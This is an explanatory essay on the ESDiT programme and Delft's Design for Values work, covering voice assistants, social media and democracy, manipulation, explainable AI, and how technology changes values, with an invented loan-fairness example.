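The programme's book treats voice assistants as an example of a conceptual gap. It is unclear what they are, because they evoke empathy but are also designed products. People have traditionally reserved "agency" and "personhood" for humans, partly because humans have intentions and perhaps free will. People could extend these concepts to humanlike machines, but would then have to rethink what the concepts mean.

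In *Alexa, who am I?* (2021), Olya Kudina, a philosopher at Delft, describes how assistants such as Siri and Alexa processed speech as commands and disregarded pleasantries, jokes and sarcasm, so users learned to be brief. Kudina suggests that such features may change what people expect of one another. Kudina also cites earlier studies by other researchers, which found that adults trusted a spoken interface more than a written one and were more willing to share personal information with it. Children tended to attribute human qualities to the devices and treat them as authorities.

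To explain this influence, Kudina adapts the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's account of interpretation as a circle, in which people approach anything new with expectations, revise them, and bring the revised expectations to the next new thing. Kudina objects that this circle connects a person directly to the world and leaves out the technology between them. Someone who wants to hear a song through a voice assistant, for example, has to phrase the request in a particular way, speak clearly and keep the room quiet. Kudina therefore replaces the circle with a figure of eight, or "hermeneutic lemniscate", which links people, technology and the surrounding culture, each of which affects how people understand the others.

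On this account, a voice assistant can influence people's moral attitudes without being an agent or a person. This is useful because people can study the influence, and design for it, before they settle what the machine is. *Alexa, Define Empowerment* encourages informed and critical use of the assistants, which Kudina and Coeckelbergh see as a way for people to regain power.

Some of Kudina's observations are now out of date. Assistants built on large language models can follow jokes and sarcasm, so people no longer learn to speak to them in short commands. The broader worry about trust has become more pressing, because a machine that converses well is easier to mistake for a person.

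Kudina's account leaves open how people ought to treat these machines, and it is not obvious that they need a new concept to decide. Dog breeders deliberately shape animals, and people still feel for a dog when someone kicks it, so empathy and responsible design can go together without much confusion. The comparison is limited, because dogs can suffer and nobody has shown that a voice assistant can. This difference suggests that the uncertainty is at least as much about a fact, whether the machine has experiences, as about the concept of a person.

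Van de Poel and colleagues also describe a view from Ubuntu philosophy that concerns the user's personhood. If people develop as persons through relationships in which they depend on one another, a machine that replaces human company could harm its user, whether or not the machine counts as a person.

The programme's book cites Kudina's 2021 article and recommends a talk by Kudina on voice assistants. According to 4TU, however, Kudina studies the ethics of AI as part of TU Delft's AI Labs programme, so the citation does not show that ESDiT funded the article.

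### Social media and the democratic public

In *Social Media and Democracy*, a chapter of the ESDiT-funded book, Ziliotti (2023) and colleagues from Twente, Utrecht and Eindhoven argue that social media have separated the demos from the public sphere. The demos is the people who govern a country, which in a modern democracy means all the citizens. The public sphere is where people exchange opinions and identify their common problems. Democratic theorists have usually assumed that the people who govern a country are also the people who debate its affairs.

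Foreign citizens, companies and campaign groups can now join a country's political debates without being able to vote there. Ziliotti and colleagues call this a conceptual misalignment between the public sphere, which has become international, and the demos, which is still national. The misalignment is between two concepts rather than between a concept and a value. They ask whether a country can still have government "by the people" if outsiders help to set its political agenda.

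Algorithms add to the problem because they choose what users see and can favour alarming material, which holds people's attention. Politicians can also use the platforms to reach voters without going through a party. A study of Twitter after the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* found that the speed of the worldwide reaction encouraged users to rely on stereotypes, which stirred up hostility between secular and Muslim groups. But social media have also brought protesters support from abroad, as with Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement.

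The book's introduction uses African societies to show how serious the separation can be. In many of them, people debate politics on platforms owned by foreign companies that national institutions have little power to check. In the democracy chapter's only African case, however, this lack of power seems to have protected a critic of the government. In January 2013 an anonymous account called Baba Jukwa began publishing reports of state corruption in Zimbabwe and attracted more than 100,000 followers. The government reportedly asked Facebook who was behind it, without success.

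Foreign ownership may therefore have protected public debate from the country's own government. Whether an international public sphere weakens self-government seems to depend on who would otherwise control the platforms. One case is not enough to support a general claim about Africa.

Ziliotti and colleagues consider public regulation and a proposal to involve citizens' juries in the main policy decisions of platform companies. They doubt that national rules would be enough, because a government cannot regulate what people produce abroad, and conclude that only a global response could work. They mention the media scholar Ingrid Volkmer's proposal to rethink the concept of the public sphere for a globalised world, but don't propose new definitions themselves.

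They anticipate the objection that public debate has always been open to foreign influence, and answer that it has never been this open. That may be true, but they don't say how much openness is too much, and the concept of the demos arguably still fits. Only citizens can vote, even if more of what they hear comes from abroad. On this view, social media cause a serious political problem without making it unclear who "the people" are.

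The chapter's argument is stronger on democracy as a way of life. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that democracy in the United States grew out of shared experience in small communities, and some Confucian theorists defend a similar ideal. If citizens share more of their experiences with strangers around the world, they may lose the shared local experience that Dewey considered essential, even if their right to vote is unchanged.

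### Manipulation and explanation

Cambridge Analytica used data from millions of Facebook users for political profiling without their knowledge. Many people felt manipulated, but it is hard to say what freedom they had lost. On one common liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices, for example by taking options away, and these users could still vote as they liked.

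Maas and Capasso discuss this case in their part of the 2022 article. They favour the view that freedom means not being under someone else's unchecked power, an older idea that the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived. On this view, it matters whether people can contest what the powerful do. Facebook's users could hardly contest political profiling they didn't know about.

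Marin, who wrote the article's section on critical thinking, argues that the frequent proposal to teach people to think more critically online treats critical thinking as a purely individual skill and ends up blaming users for an environment that the platforms designed. Nobody can scrutinise every post in a personalised feed that mixes news with entertainment. Marin would extend the concept to cover the thinker and the environment together. Designers could then support critical thinking by slowing users down, showing them more varied sources and personalising less. In one set of experiments, users who had been prompted to ask whether a news item was misinformation continued to do so on other platforms.

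Marin recommends nudges, which are changes to people's surroundings that steer their choices without removing options. This solution looks rather like the nudges using personal data that Maas and Capasso warn about. The idea of freedom as the absence of unchecked power suggests a way to tell them apart, by asking whether users know about a nudge and can object to it. Even a platform that quietly encouraged critical thinking could fail this test.

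Michael Klenk of Delft specialises in the theory and ethics of manipulation and studies questions about socially disruptive technologies, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. An account of manipulation would have to separate it from domination, since guards can have power over prisoners without ever manipulating them. The account would also have to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, or every successful political advertisement would count.

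Stefan Buijsman, also at Delft, works on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a system produced a particular result. Klenk and Buijsman both contributed to the ESDiT-funded book, but their separate research on manipulation and explainable AI may have other funders.

Explainable AI matters for meaningful human control because the tracing condition requires somebody to understand what the system can do. If users of the wolf classifier could see that it relied on snow, they would know not to trust it. But an explanation of one result may be of little help in predicting how the system will behave elsewhere. A commander could learn exactly why a drone fired at one truck and still not know what it would do in a crowded market.

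## What the programme takes from Design for Values and what it changes

Design for Values, Delft's method of turning moral values into design requirements, is much older than ESDiT. It works best when designers know what a value means before they start. But if ESDiT's members are right that technologies can change what values and concepts mean, a design may be out of date soon after engineers finish it.

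### From a value to a design requirement

Design for Values builds on value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1980s in research on how people interact with computers. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) write in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that the American method focuses particularly on finding out what the people affected by a technology value. The Delft approach came from the ethics of technology and concentrates on making ethics usable in engineering. In 2015 Jeroen van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel edited a handbook of the field, which covers particular values and areas of application. The distinction between the American and Delft approaches is not strict, and van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, uses the term "Design for Values" for the whole family of methods, including Friedman's.

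Designers start by asking which values are at stake. They consult laws, codes of conduct and the people the technology affects, including those who never use it. They don't have to accept everything they hear. Some people may think it important to treat those of another race differently, but that doesn't make discrimination a moral value. Designers then decide what each value means, turn it into requirements, settle conflicts between values, test a prototype and monitor the product in use.

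The central tool is the values hierarchy, whose three layers are values, norms and design requirements. A norm describes what respecting the value involves in a particular setting, and a requirement is specific enough to build. Van de Poel's example is a health app designed for privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need to be able to choose who sees their data and change that choice later. On a third view, privacy means information goes only where people would find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer. The app then needs built-in rules about where data can go.

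### A loan system as an illustration

Van de Poel and colleagues mention biased lending only in passing, so the details of this example are invented. A bank wants an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and fairness is one of the values the system must respect. The designers understand fairness as equal opportunity. Their norm is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. The requirement is that the system approve loans for 90% of such people in every group.

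Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 600 would. In each group, the system approves 90% of those who would repay and, by mistake, 10% of those who wouldn't. It therefore gives loans to 740 people in group A and 580 in group B, and meets the requirement.

But fairness can also mean equal outcomes. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, point out that people interpret justice in both ways. If the public came to expect equal outcomes from lenders, the same system would fail even though its code had not changed.

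| Layer | Fairness as equal opportunity | Fairness as equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| Norm | People who would repay have the same chance of a loan | Each group gets loans at the same rate |
| Design requirement | Approve 90% of those who would repay in each group | Approve the same percentage of all applicants in each group |
| Result | Pass (90% and 90%) | Fail (74% and 58%) |

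Only the name of the value at the top stays the same. The bank has to rewrite the norm and the requirement, adjust the system and test it again. It may also need different data, because checking for equal outcomes only requires counting approvals, while checking for equal opportunity requires estimating how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If a regulator only raised the required 90% to 95%, the bank could keep both the value and the norm.

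The loan system might itself cause the change. When loan officers decided case by case, few people could see a pattern. A system that scores everyone by the same rule makes the gap between 74% and 58% easy to calculate, and people who see that gap may start to judge lending by its results for whole groups. In Hopster and colleagues' terms, they would probably have adopted a new conception of fairness rather than a new concept, but the bank would have to redesign the system either way.

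### How technology changes values

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, draw on John Dewey to explain such changes. They treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. Sometimes a value doesn't suit a new situation. People feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what, which Dewey called an indeterminate situation. They then try to work out what the problem is and what to do about it, and may revise the value they started with.

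Technology changes values mainly by creating situations that people's existing understanding of those values doesn't help them deal with. When Google introduced Google Glass in 2013, it presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. This didn't help the people nearby, who couldn't tell whether the camera in the glasses was filming them. They became suspicious of wearers on dates and in cinemas and locker rooms, and began to describe privacy in other ways, including as the courtesy of not paying attention to strangers.

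Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three patterns:

- **Value dynamism:** people reinterpret a value for one case. Jane and her brother have four slices of bread, and Jane decides that three are a fair share for her because she is much hungrier.
- **Value adaptation:** the reinterpretation spreads. If many people reach similar conclusions in many situations, the shared idea of justice may shift from equal shares to shares according to need.
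- **Value emergence:** a new value develops because the existing ones don't help. Sustainability is their example. The term dates from German forestry in 1713, but only in the twentieth century did it become a widely shared value.

These patterns are hard to tell apart in practice. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand the removal of some information about them online, as value adaptation, but they admit that it could be an example of either of the other two. A 1974 British law already allowed people not to disclose some old convictions, so the internet may only have required a new balance between existing values.

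Their account also focuses more on how a value spreads than on what happens when it doesn't. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* gives more weight to polarisation and to value schemes that people cannot reconcile. That emphasis may suit the loan example better, since borrowers who benefit from one meaning of fairness have little reason to adopt the other.

### Looking for value change in scientific articles

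Sarkar's complaint that the ESDiT book lacked a strong empirical method applies less to the Delft work on values. In *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*, De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021) searched for values in the titles, keywords and abstracts of academic articles. One of their datasets contained 21,731 articles on nuclear energy, and another covered energy policy.

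Searching for the name of a value misses many relevant texts. For example, one article described a method of combining readings from household electricity meters. This is a recognised way to protect privacy, but the article's title, keywords and abstract did not contain the word "privacy". De Wildt and colleagues therefore used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They supplied "anchor words" such as "sustainable" and "durable" to steer a topic towards a particular value, then calculated the percentage of each year's articles that addressed that value. They tested five hypotheses.

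| Hypothesis | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sustainability emerged in energy policy in the 1980s | It appeared in the 1970s, before authors used the word |
| Efficiency and economic viability come first, and moral and societal values later | Mostly confirmed, with justice appearing only in the last decade or so |
| Changes in priorities affect how widely people use a technology | Safety gained importance in articles on nuclear energy as fewer new reactors opened |
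| People increasingly understand privacy in terms of information | Privacy of communication grew, but other meanings remained |
| Engineers specify safety differently over time | Systems that rely on natural forces such as gravity joined older ones that need an operator or electrical control |

The last two findings matter for design because the new meanings didn't replace the old ones. A bank might likewise have to satisfy both people who want equal opportunity and people who want equal outcomes.

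The method can show correlations but not causes. For instance, some historians think orders for American reactors had stopped coming in before safety became the main concern. An increase in articles on safety may also mean that engineers found more ways to improve safety, not that they cared about it more. Academic authors may not share the priorities of the wider public, and there are few articles from the early years of some technologies.

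The choice of words is also a problem, especially for the finding about sustainability. De Wildt and colleagues suggest that early authors may have expressed the idea with words like "renewable". But someone in the 1970s could have supported renewable energy to reduce dependence on imported oil, without thinking much about sustainability, and the model would have difficulty distinguishing the two motives.

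### Designing for values that may change

In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) observed that writers on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change after people start using a technology. He proposed a taxonomy of such changes, which he and colleagues later illustrated with examples. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did. An existing value can become relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines when people living nearby complained of the noise. Priorities can shift, as when car designers began to pay more attention to pedestrians. People can also change what a value means or how they translate it into requirements.

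In the loan example, a new or newly relevant value would add a branch to the hierarchy. A change in priorities could leave the branches as they are but alter the compromise between fairness and another aim, such as limiting the bank's losses from bad loans.

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend anticipating changes where possible and monitoring a technology throughout its life. To anticipate changes, designers can write scenarios of how a technology and people's values might develop together, as de Wildt and Schweizer (2022) did for digital voice assistants in *Exploring value change*. To monitor a technology, they can use ValueMonitor, which searches texts for values, including those the writers don't name.

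Since nobody can foresee every change, Van Der Weij and colleagues also suggest three design strategies. An adaptable technology is one that people can alter, such as an app with adjustable settings. A technology that is flexible in use is one that people can use in different ways without altering it, such as a thermostat with a manual setting. A value-robust design remains good enough even if people come to rank or understand the relevant values differently.

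For a loan system, adaptability could mean keeping the fairness rule separate from the program that predicts repayment, so that the bank can replace one without rebuilding the other. This would also make it easier for the bank to weaken the rule when fairness became expensive. For value robustness, Van Der Weij and colleagues want a design that is good enough under several sets of values, but they propose choosing the one with the best average score. A design can have a good average and still score terribly under one set, so designers would also need a minimum score for each set.

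These strategies also depend on knowing which values a system embodies, a subject Van de Poel took up in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). His 2024 chapter suggests testing whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it as its designers planned. But the chapter concedes that there are no good methods yet for validating that a design embodies its intended values, and few well-evaluated examples of the approach from the start of a design process to the end. The bank, for example, can measure whether it approves both groups at the same rate, but it can't establish from that whether fairness requires equal rates.

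### Adding conceptual engineering to the method

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven write that Delft researchers had worked for decades on translating values into requirements, but realised at the end of 2020 that their concepts might be inadequate. Design for Values already included a step for comparing different meanings of a value, but it had no general way to choose between them and tended to overlook the possibility that designers might need a new meaning.

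Their solution is to ask what a concept is for. In the discovery phase, designers work out the concept's current function from its history or from typical uses. In the justificatory phase, they ask whether it should have that function. In the constructive phase, they look for the meaning that best fulfils the function, which may be a current one, one borrowed from another context or a new one.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply this to a non-profit that wants to build a social network that respects its users' freedom. If freedom means the absence of obstacles, the network should interfere as little as possible. If it means self-determination, the network should help users pursue their own goals. They assume that the function of calling people free is to indicate that those people stand in a desirable relation to the powerful. Neither meaning fulfils this function well, because a company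 could respect both and still have the power to interfere whenever it liked. They therefore borrow the idea of freedom as non-domination, which Maas and Capasso also applied to Cambridge Analytica, and derive the requirement that the network be decentralised, perhaps with a blockchain.

The example shows how the phases connect, but the result depends on an assumption about the function of freedom. If that function is to describe people's relation to the powerful, non-domination is almost certain to be the preferred conception. Someone who thought the function was to protect people from interference would design a different network. Decentralisation may also not be enough to prevent domination, because whoever runs a small part of a network can still have unchecked power over the people who use it.

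The same method could help the bank. If the function of calling a loan decision fair is to tell rejected applicants whether they have grounds for complaint, equal opportunity seems the better choice, because it concerns how the bank treats people who would repay. If the function is to stop lending from deepening existing inequalities, the case for equal outcomes is stronger. The two sides would then know what they disagree about, but they would still have to settle which function matters more.

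### Two grants and an institute

Much of the work on value change belongs to van de Poel's own project, funded by European Research Council (ERC) grant 788321. The 2018 article already acknowledges this grant, so Delft's interest in the subject predates ESDiT. De Wildt and colleagues, and van de Poel in his 2024 chapter, acknowledge only the ERC. Van de Poel and Kudina also had ERC funding but describe their article as a contribution to ESDiT as well. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre supported Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's article, and Veluwenkamp's research was part of ESDiT under its NWO grant.

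The European Commission's CORDIS list of publications from the ERC project, *Design for changing values*, includes van de Poel's 2020 article on AI, the paper by Van Der Weij and colleagues, Kudina's 2021 article on voice assistants, several of Klenk's publications on manipulation, and an article on geoengineering that Hofbauer co-wrote. These works are close to ESDiT's interests and have authors with links to the programme, but CORDIS lists them as results of the ERC project. This doesn't rule out additional support from ESDiT.

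The Delft Design for Values Institute and ESDiT share a research topic and at least one publication, as well as researchers. In July 2019, the institute presented van de Poel's project as unusual because it connected value sensitive design with value change caused by technology (Delft Design for Values, 2019). The institute also lists van de Poel and Kudina's article under the "value-change" theme of its publication list. These links are evidence of an intellectual connection, but not of a joint budget or a formal agreement.

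### What is left to judge a design by

If values can change, engineers may seem to have no fixed standard for judging a design. A bank that failed a fairness test could reply that fairness now means something else.

Part of the answer is that what people value can differ from what they ought to value. Van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) treats descriptive and normative accounts of value change as relatively independent. If people stopped minding discrimination, their values would have changed, but that wouldn't give the bank a reason to discriminate. The article also raises the question of whether moral values themselves can change. If they can, this distinction is not enough to answer the objection.

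Van de Poel and Kudina also argue that a revised value has to resolve the situation that made people uneasy, which depends largely on the world outside people's beliefs. Google could define privacy as the wearer's control over data, but people nearby would still not know whether the wearer was filming them. A judgement also gains support when it fits earlier judgements and those of other people. The bank would have to reconcile its new definition with everything else people believe about lending and discrimination.

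This is a good reply to the claim that anything goes, but it is less helpful for deciding when a situation has been resolved, and for whom. Rejected applicants may stop complaining because lending has become fairer or because they have given up. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven have a similar difficulty. They allow designers to revise a concept's function for moral reasons but leave open which reasons should prevail. Van de Poel accepts this openness, arguing that a method for people who disagree about morality shouldn't depend on one moral theory.

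The bank could still make it harder to change the definition of fairness for its own convenience by reporting its results under both the old and the new definitions. Anyone could then see that a gap of 16 percentage points counted as a pass only after the bank switched from equal outcomes to equal opportunity.
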